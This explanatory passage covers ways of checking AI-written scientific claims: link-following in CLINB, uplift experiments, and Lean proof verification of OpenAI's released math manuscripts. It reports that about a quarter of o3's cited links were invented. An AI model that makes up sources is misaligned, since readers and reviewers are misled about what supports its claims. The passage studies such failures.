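Some claims can be tested without relying on anyone's judgment. A few LifeSciBench criteria, for example, require a number within a stated range, which a calculation can check. In CLINB, a program followed the web links in each answer and found that about a quarter of the links from OpenAI's o3 were invented. The program could not open as many as half of the sources, often because of paywalls, so a working link did not show that the source supported the claim.

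Experiments can test claims about nature. To check the grapefruit answer, researchers can give volunteers simvastatin with juice or with water and compare the levels of the drug in their blood. They can also test whether a model is useful by comparing how well people complete the same task with and without access to it, using a separate group for each condition. Pencharz and colleagues call such studies the gold standard for measuring helpfulness, but the studies are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

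The strictest check is in mathematics, where Lean, a program introduced in 2013, verifies each step of a proof written as computer code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this eases a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no mathematician can personally check every result.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, far more than a panel could quickly grade. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code, although about 45% of the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

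A Lean check applies only to the statement in the code. Xena notes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not confirm the conjecture. A mathematician therefore has to compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper, which usually takes much less time than checking the proof. Xena also recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it, partly because Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability. Proof checkers also cannot show whether a theorem is important or a paper is clear.

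Answers to many scientific questions can't be checked this way, at least for now. Physicists have done thousands of experiments on cuprates without settling why they superconduct. Nobody can yet observe the climate of 2100, and it would be unethical to give people a harmful dose of a drug to see whether a warning is right. The senior academics in CLINB classed 29% of its questions as open, meaning scientists are still actively debating them. Other questions call for a judgement that no measurement could replace, such as whether a review treats rival theories fairly or which research idea deserves funding.

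A single answer can contain claims of both kinds. The pharmacist can check the claimed effect of grapefruit on simvastatin against measured blood levels, then ask the pharmacologists whether the warning is clear enough for a patient.
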